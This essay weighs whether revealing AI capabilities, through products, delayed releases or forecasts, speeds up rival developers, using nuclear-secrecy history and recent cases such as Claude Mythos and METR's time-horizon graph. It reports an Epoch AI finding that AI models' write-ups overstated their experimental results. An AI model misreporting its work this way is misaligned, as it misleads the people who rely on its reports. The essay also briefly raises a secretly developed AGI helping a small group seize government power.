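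Skilled people also carry what they know to new employers. In the 1930s Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. The Berkeley group that invented it had published many papers, but Tuve still hired one of its graduates to be sure of success. Weapon scientists seem to have made such moves less often than governments feared. According to Physics Today, would-be nuclear states don't seem to have recruited unemployed Soviet scientists, although Dennis cites one whom Iran apparently brought in. AI researchers can change jobs much more freely. Geoffrey Irving, for example, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind shortly before his team began the work that led to Gopher. He has said that the team wanted large models for safety research, and nothing suggests that he passed on secrets. But a researcher who has worked on a large project brings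 experience that papers don't contain.

The newest route is distillation, or training a model on the answers of one that a competitor already sells. The follower doesn't need to know how the competitor's model acquired its abilities. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that documents can't pass on tacit knowledge was about documents that give instructions. Training on hundreds of thousands of worked examples is more like watching an expert at work than reading a manual, and it can pass on habits that the developers never noticed and couldn't have described.

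A laboratory that trains a model on a competitor's answers copies that model's skill without gaining its developers' ability to run a very large training job, find the bugs in it or decide what to try next. The laboratory also depends on the competitor continuing to sell access. A developer can make copying harder by hiding part of what the model produces, as OpenAI did with o1's reasoning, but can't prevent it while customers can see the answers.

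### Can AI agents supply the missing skill?

If AI agents could do the engineering and research, a follower with money would hardly need experienced staff. Epoch AI tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to come up with something as good as a training method that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that knew of the method did better, but still didn't fully solve the task.

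The older models had to discover the method themselves, while the newer ones were more like a follower who had read about it. Knowing of the method probably helped the newer models, but they may also have been more capable in general, so we can't tell from the test how much of the improvement came from the knowledge. Epoch AI could find out by describing the method to the two older models and running them again. The newer models still fell short, which suggests that carrying out a known idea takes some skill they lacked.

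Epoch AI also found that the older models' write-ups overstated their results. This would be a serious problem for the followers who most need the help. An experienced researcher might notice that a claimed improvement is too good to be true, but a team without one would be like the three physicists at Livermore, who trusted their design more than the laboratory's reviewers did. AI developers can at least test an idea far more cheaply than a weapon designer can, by training a small model and measuring its loss. But, as Magic found, what helps a tiny model may do nothing for a large one. A team that can't judge which results will hold at full scale has to pay for large training runs to find out, so it needs more compute than a more skilled team would.

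## Can the fact that something works be kept secret?

If the strong claim is right, a developer who wants to protect a discovery has to hide the achievement itself. This is difficult because staff talk, spies report and rivals may notice that something is missing, as Soviet readers may have noticed the sentence deleted from the Smyth Report.

### How physicists stopped publishing

Leo Szilard had wanted physicists to keep work on nuclear chain reactions quiet since 1935. Spencer Weart's history *Scientists with a secret* recounts how he nearly succeeded in the spring of 1939, soon after experiments at Columbia University showed that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. The Columbia group asked a journal to hold back the group's papers, and Szilard's circle proposed that other laboratories do the same. Journals would still receive papers and record who had been first,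 but would print nothing until it seemed safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would read one another's manuscripts.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Its members had already published their own discovery of the neutrons, and a mistaken American news report had convinced them that the important results were already public. They also expected somebody to break the pact and take the credit, which might cost them funding, and they doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay out of Germany. On 22 April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus released. Weart credits the French results with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

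American physicists began restricting what they published on fission a year later. In June 1940 two Berkeley scientists published a step towards making plutonium without realising its relevance to a bomb, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee was deciding, without government involvement, what American scientists could publish on the subject.

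Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson kept secret a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. Fermi had thought withholding it was absurd, but gave in when a senior colleague asked. German scientists got their own measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If so, silence protected the knowledge of which approach would work very well, although the silence itself also revealed something.

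### What Flyorov noticed

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck. Two years later, he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans must have a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he warned that if the West built a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

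He was right about the project, but the silence alone didn't prove it. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work, and many American physicists had moved to radar. The timing was more suspicious, since the American papers stopped appearing about a year and a half before the United States entered the war. At most, the silence showed that capable people thought the subject worth hiding, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. It wasn't evidence that a bomb would work, which the Americans themselves didn't yet know.

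It isn't clear that Stalin saw the letter. The popular account is that it worked, and Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme. Historians of the programme are more doubtful. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, wrote that it wasn't clear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself.

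In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway gives spies most of the credit. A British government report concluding that a bomb was possible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Beria suspected the British had planted it. After later reports about German research, Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. He signed the order on 28 September 1942, five months after Flyorov's letter.

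The Soviet atomic project was still small in May 1945, when Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000, mostly in mining and construction. Some of that growth was possible only because the war had ended, but American secrecy seems to have had some effect even though it failed to keep spies out. Soviet agents had reported that a test was due in July 1945, and Holloway thinks Stalin may have heard this before he met Truman at Potsdam, yet Hiroshima shocked him.

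### Finished models that the public didn't see

AI laboratories have also kept quiet about models, sometimes for as long as a year.

| Model | Finished | Made public | Delay | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About October 2019 | May 2020 | About 7 months | DeepMind began scaling up language models; Google published Meena, a chatbot that took about a third of GPT-3's compute |
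| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 | About 12 months | Naver, AI21 Labs, and Microsoft with Nvidia announced models of GPT-3's size or larger |
| First Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | Nearly a year | OpenAI released ChatGPT |

Cottier guesses that OpenAI spent about three of the seven months testing GPT-3 and writing the paper, which leaves a deliberate delay of about four. Cameron, the OpenAI staff member whom Shevlane interviewed, said that delay was one of the things the team could do about the risks of advanced AI, but added, "it's months, it doesn't really count."

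Cottier's figures give some support to Cameron's view. If the news of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, then holding it back for four months didn't prevent that effect but delayed it by at most four months, and by less if the news had already got out. Cottier noticed that a journalist seems to have described DALL-E, OpenAI's image-making model, 11 months before OpenAI announced it, and rumours were central to the 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof.

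DeepMind had less to hide, because GPT-3 was public by the time Gopher was finished and everyone knew that such a model could be built. Outsiders didn't know that a second laboratory had built a better one. DeepMind's silence may have spared OpenAI some competitive pressure, but it left governments and researchers with a mistaken idea of how close the race was.

Anthropic held back the first Claude because of the demonstration effect. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it doesn't want to speed up AI progress and so tries to be careful about demonstrating advanced abilities, even when it publishes nothing about how it achieved them. It used Claude for safety research and released it only once publicly available models had nearly caught up.

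OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it showed the public what Claude could have shown them earlier. If Anthropic had launched a chatbot that summer, it might have set off the same rush about five months sooner, but nobody can know, since ChatGPT owed some of its success to being free and easy to use. Either way, Anthropic could delay a demonstration only until a competitor made one.

### Announcing Claude Mythos without releasing it

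On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a detailed account of the model's abilities, but didn't put it on sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was mainly because the model was strikingly better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Defenders could use this ability to make repairs, but attackers could use it too. Anthropic therefore gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for security work, though its own safety policy didn't require this restriction.

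Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so the complete silence lasted at most six weeks. *Claude Mythos* (2026), a marketing blog post by Build Fast with AI, reports that news of the model leaked by accident on 26 March.

If the strong claim is right, this approach protects the wrong thing, because it withholds the model but reveals that such a model is possible. The value of withholding the model was soon tested. On 13 May the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was comparable and that anyone could use it. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested both on expert-level tasks, and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Five weeks is too short to train such a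 model in response to an announcement, so OpenAI was almost certainly developing it already.

The two models may not have been as close as that suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and that both models scored near the maximum on several of the tests. It combined results from about 15 tests and found that the version Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend (range: three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

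Other people found that existing models could reproduce some of Anthropic's showcase results. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two independent attempts, neither of which disputed Mythos's overall performance. In one, the security company AISLE gave smaller models, some of them partly open, extracts that Anthropic had published. The extracts were a large hint, because the models didn't have to work out where to look. The Intrinsic Perspective says that a thorough search with existing models could reproduce the flagship example. Its author argues that laboratories should test older models on the same task before announcing a new ability, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the result came from a better model or a bigger budget.

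That test would also show how much an announcement helps attackers. If only the new model can do something, attackers who hear about it still have to wait for a comparable model. If an older model can do it with enough effort, attackers learn from the announcement that the effort is worthwhile, and withholding the new model doesn't stop them.

Anthropic partly lifted the restriction on 9 June, after nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company put Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. A small group of approved users got Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model.

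### The case against developing AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, once thought openness about advanced AI was bad for humanity because it would speed up a race. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains why he changed his mind. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it, and expects them to wait longer for AGI because they will fear competitors, public anger and being shut down.

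Kokotajlo's main worry is that few people would check the system. A few dozen employees would judge whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak the secret. He thinks the most likely result is a system that its makers wrongly believe is safe. If it did turn out to be safe, the same small group would control something that could help them take over the government, and the public wouldn't know enough to object.

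The six weeks before the Mythos announcement are a mild example. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. Its own employees did the review, and Anthropic later wrote that using the model internally had exposed problems in its safety processes. Outsiders learned of this only because the company chose to publish it.

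Kokotajlo also doubts that secrecy slows anyone down. He thinks competitors will race "pretty much as hard as they can" whatever they hear, and that China's government will find out anyway. He says the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. GPT-5.5 arrived soon after Mythos, which fits this view. In the simple model, these competitors are believers, so they gain little from a demonstration.

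The Soviet comparison is less helpful to him, because Hiroshima moved Stalin more than his spies' reports did. China's leaders might likewise discount a spy's report but respond to a public announcement. Cottier's six-month estimate for GPT-3 also counts against the idea that competitors always race as hard as they can.

Kokotajlo proposes that AI companies report what their best internal models can do, publish their reasons for thinking those models are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access, while keeping the weights secret. He concedes that some dangerous people would learn some things sooner as a result, and he isn't confident about the details.

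### When a delay is worth having

A delay is easier to defend than lasting secrecy, and Szilard's 1939 proposal already answered some of Kokotajlo's objections. Under his plan, other laboratories would have checked the results in manuscript, and the journals would have protected each author's claim to have been first. Szilard later suggested extra pay for young physicists, who gave up the most by not publishing. Anderson, for example, held back his doctoral thesis. But a single refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Weart still thought that "late may be far better than never," though he knew how late the Americans had started.

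The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted Anthropic's argument for restricting Mythos, which was that the software industry needed time to prepare. Defenders seem to have used that time. Epoch AI counted the serious weaknesses that 21 large organisations publicly disclosed, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. It cautions that older models might have found many of them too, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use and far more people were looking.

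OpenAI delayed GPT-3 by four months, but hardly anyone could use the time because people outside the company didn't know there was anything to prepare for. Anthropic could have briefed its partners in private instead of making an announcement, but dozens of organisations would then have had to keep the secret. If the report of a leak in March is right, Anthropic had trouble keeping it even by itself.

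## Do AI forecasts reveal anything that products have not already shown?

AI laboratories can try to hide their own results, but most forecasters have no secret results to hide, because they work from models that anyone can use and figures that companies have already published. The worry is that competitors might learn much of what they would learn from a demonstration by reading a convincing forecast.

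### What a forecast can contain

Forecasts and trend research draw on four sorts of material.

| Material | Example | What a competitor could learn | Was it visible in products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of released models | The length of coding task that a model on sale can finish | How able the model is, and occasionally an ability nobody had looked for | Mostly, to anyone who ran the tests |
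| Trends assembled from scattered public data | The growth of training compute over ten years | How fast others are moving and what keeping up will cost | Yes, with some work |
| Facts about unreleased systems | Scores of models that a laboratory uses only internally | That something has already worked | No |
| Arguments that something not yet built is feasible | A case that AI will soon do AI research unaided | A reason to try, if the argument persuades | No |

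Assembling public facts can reveal something new, as Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb did by showing readers which of many published hints were right. A trend line usually reveals less. Cottier's five trend lines for GPT-3's training compute put its arrival at dates up to five and a half years apart, so a rival who had drawn them in 2019 would have learned little about when to expect it.

### How persuasive a forecast has to be

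In the simple model with one candidate method, people start work once they put the probability that the project is feasible above 0.125. A doubter who starts at 0.10 needs evidence only about 1.3 times as likely if the project is feasible as if it is not. For a sceptic who starts at 0.01, the evidence must be about 14 times as likely if the project is feasible as if it is not.

Suppose a forecaster would predict success for 90% of feasible projects, but also for 60% of infeasible ones. A prediction of success is then 1.5 times as likely if the project is feasible as if it isn't. It raises the doubter's probability that the project is feasible from 0.10 to about 0.14, which is enough for her to start, but it raises the sceptic's only from 0.01 to 0.015. For one forecaster to convince the sceptic, that forecaster would have to predict success for no more than about one in 16 infeasible projects.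 Seven forecasters like the first could together convince the sceptic if they judged independently. But AI forecasters read the same charts and one another's work, so seven of them may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent forecasters.

Once a product has shown that something works, a team's belief that it can be done is close to 1. Even a forecast strong enough to convince the sceptic would raise that belief only from 0.99 to 0.9993. The team's expected return on a year's work would rise from $39.6 million to just under $40 million. Since the work costs $5 million, its plans wouldn't change.

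A forecast can still change what people think the prize is worth or what the work will cost. The doubters at 0.10 would start, without changing their minds about feasibility, if they came to expect a prize of more than $250 million instead of $200 million, or a yearly cost below $4 million instead of $5 million. Either change would also be enough for a slow team that knew the thing was possible but would need 50 years to do it. Revenue forecasts and charts of falling compute prices can change both estimates, so trend research can draw in money long after the demonstration.

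### What ChatGPT told Google

Google had already built chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had published Meena in 2020 and announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021. The New York Times reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA.

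Google's engineers already knew that a chatbot was possible when ChatGPT came out. The company learned from its release that the public wanted one badly enough to threaten Google's search business. In the model, V rose while p barely moved. A forecaster might have predicted this demand a year earlier, but a competitor's popular product is much harder to dismiss than a forecast. The evidence of demand has grown since. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in 2023 and said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. A forecast is unlikely to persuade anyone who has seen those numbers and still doubts that such products are worth building.

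### The case for telling people what models can do

The best-known argument for openness about AI capabilities is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. He argued that sharing what current models can and can't do significantly reduces the risks of powerful AI, even though it may attract more or better investment. He was mainly concerned with agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. He favored sharing the tests, the results and frank accounts of strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results.

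The argument rests on two independent claims. The first is that people will handle the dangers better if they understand what models can do. The second is that speeding up work on agents does no harm and may help, partly because people can more easily follow an agent that splits a task into simple steps.

One commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* agreed that sharing was probably good overall but rejected the claim about agents. The commenter expected developers to train models on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which would give them less reason to keep the steps readable. That prediction held up fairly well, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. But reasoning models still write out their steps, so Christiano's view wasn't entirely wrong.

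The claim about understanding also has a weakness. Learning that a model is dangerous helps only if somebody has a plan for what to do next. Otherwise, the people who use the information most may be those who want to build the next model. A plan had at least begun to form by 2024, when sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Many proposals of this kind require a developer to act once its models reach a certain level of ability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, pointed out in a call for research proposals that such commitments depend on accurate tests. Without published measurements, outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had reached the level at which it had promised to act.

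### When test results help a competitor

Christiano also helped to write *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which appeared a few months before his post and describes the hazards of the same kind of work. Its lead author, Toby Shevlane, and his colleagues warned that test results showing a new offensive technology could attract money to weapons programmes, hacking or the digital repression of citizens. They compared this with the saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible.

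They also listed hazards unrelated to feasibility. A developer could make a model more dangerous by training it on the test questions. If researchers train a dangerous model to study it, others could steal it. Techniques for getting the best performance out of one model could help anyone with a similar model.

That last hazard is an exception to the rule that measuring released models reveals nothing new. Researchers discovered only many months after GPT-3 came out that asking a model to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers. Customers had been using a product with this ability all along. GPT-5.5 Pro's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a later example. A tester who works harder than ordinary users may be the first to show what a product can do, and everyone who has the product can then use the ability immediately.

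Shevlane and colleagues also worry that rivals who see the results will cut back on safety to catch up. In an economic model of AI races that they cite, this danger depends on how strongly extra spending affects a laboratory's chance of winning. When the effect is weak, the race is safe whether or not laboratories know each other's strength. When it is moderate, secrecy is more dangerous than openness. Openness is more dangerous only when extra spending comes close to deciding the race. It is hard to say which case fits AI. Followers have been catching up within months, which suggests that no single lead is decisive, but a laboratory that expects AI to speed up its own development may believe that the next lead will be decisive.

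### The graph everyone watches

METR's time horizons are the most widely read measurements of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long human experts typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, a tenfold increase each year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

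Many people follow the METR graph closely. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that on some days the whole tech world seems to hang on its latest update. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said the graph introduced many people to the case that AI will be a big deal. If trend research does harm by drawing attention, this graph is a likely source.

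A competing laboratory would learn very little about feasibility from the graph. It could rent the models METR tested and measure how long the tasks take people, and the results don't show how anyone trained the models. The graph does show how fast models are improving. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a laboratory four months behind the leader is selling a model that can handle tasks less than half as long. That might well alarm its managers, though their customers would probably tell them the same thing.

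The pace is also the more reliable part of the graph. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's update also covers work that is hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A laboratory could take these results as a hint about where to direct its research, but its own staff run into the same weaknesses daily.

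### What leaked through the redactions

Information about unreleased models can go beyond what products have shown, because customers cannot check it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data, including scores for unreleased models, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was taking out information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions.

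The most important conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains why nobody could have settled this from products. The scores of public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models rule that out.

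The news led professional forecasters to change their forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compared METR's estimate with *AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress that the same group, the AI Futures Project, had published in April 2025, and found that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The group then brought forward its forecast of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

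Mowshowitz was less impressed, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months and Anthropic had recently estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. He was surprised that others, including METR's own team, were surprised. But readers discount what a company says about itself, and an outside tester who has seen the data is more believable. In terms of the model, if the speedup weren't real, METR would have been much less likely to report one than a company would have been to claim one.

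The redacted report also left clues in its graph of Anthropic's models, some of which were labelled only with names such as "Model 2". In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of these unnamed models shared dates with public ones and scored within two points of them. dprkay inferred that each came from the same pretraining as its public counterpart, and guessed that another unnamed model was a Mythos model, based on its timing and score. These are only guesses, but a rival laboratory could make better ones.

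Anthropic drew the line roughly where Groves did in 1945, publishing the result and withholding the evidence of how it came about. A laboratory deciding whether to use its scarce compute on AI agents that do research can still learn from the result that such agents are feasible, and get some direction. OpenAI, which has its own agents and records, would have learned much less. OpenAI's loss record, published later that month, belongs in the same category because it includes a model that the public couldn't use.

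### Arguments made before there was anything to show

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people in the field interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

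Altman had some reason to tease a critic, and nobody can measure "more than anyone else." The claim about DeepMind is more specific. Its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. The timing also fits the model. In 2010 no product had shown that AGI was possible, and most investors were far below any threshold for funding research on it. An argument that AGI could be built, from someone who had thought about it for years, could persuade the few who were close to that threshold. A warning also raises V, because a technology that could destroy the world sounds like one that could make its owner rich.

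In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, which argued from trend lines that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the American government would need to run its own AGI project. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. So the argument did attract investment. But a fund that mostly buys shares from other investors does little directly to speed up research, and by then large technology companies were spending far more on AI than the fund could.

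*AI 2027* reached people in government. In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked about a pause in AI development, he wondered whether China would pause too. His answer is a fair example of how a warning can strengthen the motive to race, but Vance would have known about competition with China without reading *AI 2027*, and it is hard to name a policy that the scenario caused.

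Both essays appeared after ChatGPT, when few people with money still doubted that AI worked. They could affect V by making readers expect more from AI, and sooner. Yudkowsky's early warnings had also affected p.

### Forecasts that were too low

Most AI forecasts have lagged behind what laboratories achieved, so they probably didn't show the laboratories what was achievable. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

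| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
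| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | Anthropic: about $65 billion |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on both tests. He still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, because events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones was about 2054. OpenAI's model proved the Navier–Stokes result less than two years later. If the team in the simple model had used the survey to judge its own chances, it wouldn't have started. An even chance of success over 30 years is a rate of about 2.3% a year, so a year's work would be worth $4.6 million and cost $5 million. OpenAI kept trying its models on unsolved problems, so it evidently trusted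 its own results more than the survey.

Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, with predicting something like this in July 2025, and quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the forecast "pure fantasy". A correct forecast has little demonstration value if readers can't tell it from a wrong one.

A laboratory that has already passed a forecast therefore learns nothing from it about what can be done, but it can learn that investors, officials and perhaps rivals don't expect what it has. It might use this to raise money on better terms later, or to announce a model when the surprise will have the most effect. A laboratory that is behind might take false comfort from a low forecast and slow down. Forecasts that are too low have the opposite effect of a demonstration, and they mostly harm governments and companies that prepare too late.

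Some errors run the other way. In January, Cotra forecast that METR's 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours makes the January forecast look about right, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

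Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts overstate what AI does in real work. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw internally and 41 times as long as Google's, and the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long. Todd and Naam can both be right, because test scores can rise faster than anyone expected while AI's performance on messy research tasks lags behind. If Naam is right, an investor who takes the graph literally will expect AI to replace skilled staff sooner than it can, and will overpay to invest in it. The extra money would speed up AI development because of a false belief, whereas a demonstration speeds it up by showing people what can actually be done.

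### Which forecasts call for caution

A forecast has a demonstration effect only if someone who could act on it still doubts that the capability is possible. Hardly any capable laboratory has such doubts about what released models can do. The people who gain most from measurements of these models are those who can't easily run the tests themselves. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the METR graph is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which governments use as a summary of the science. That benefit seems to far outweigh the little that rivals learn, except when a test uncovers a dangerous ability in a model people already have. The tester then has good reason to tell the developer first, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software.

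Trends assembled from public data also reveal little that products have not already shown, though they may do more to attract money. Withholding them would achieve little, because the companies with the most to spend can assemble them from the same sources.

Facts about unreleased systems have the most demonstration value, and they are also the most useful warnings. The estimate that persuaded Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward could also have persuaded a legislator to act or a rival to hurry. METR and Anthropic published the conclusion without the evidence, which keeps most of the warning and gives rivals less information they can use. But readers then have to trust METR's reading of data that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations. Withholding the evidence this way also lets a company with a commercial interest decide what would help its rivals.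 An independent reviewer or a regulator could decide instead, but would also have to keep the evidence secret.

The effect of arguments about things nobody has built is the hardest to judge, because it depends on who believes them. For example, no product has shown that AI can do AI research unaided, as one forecast might predict for 2027. The leading laboratories are already working towards this, so such a forecast gives them little reason to try harder. It might still sway governments that haven't decided whether to fund their own programmes, but it could persuade one to start a programme and another to regulate.
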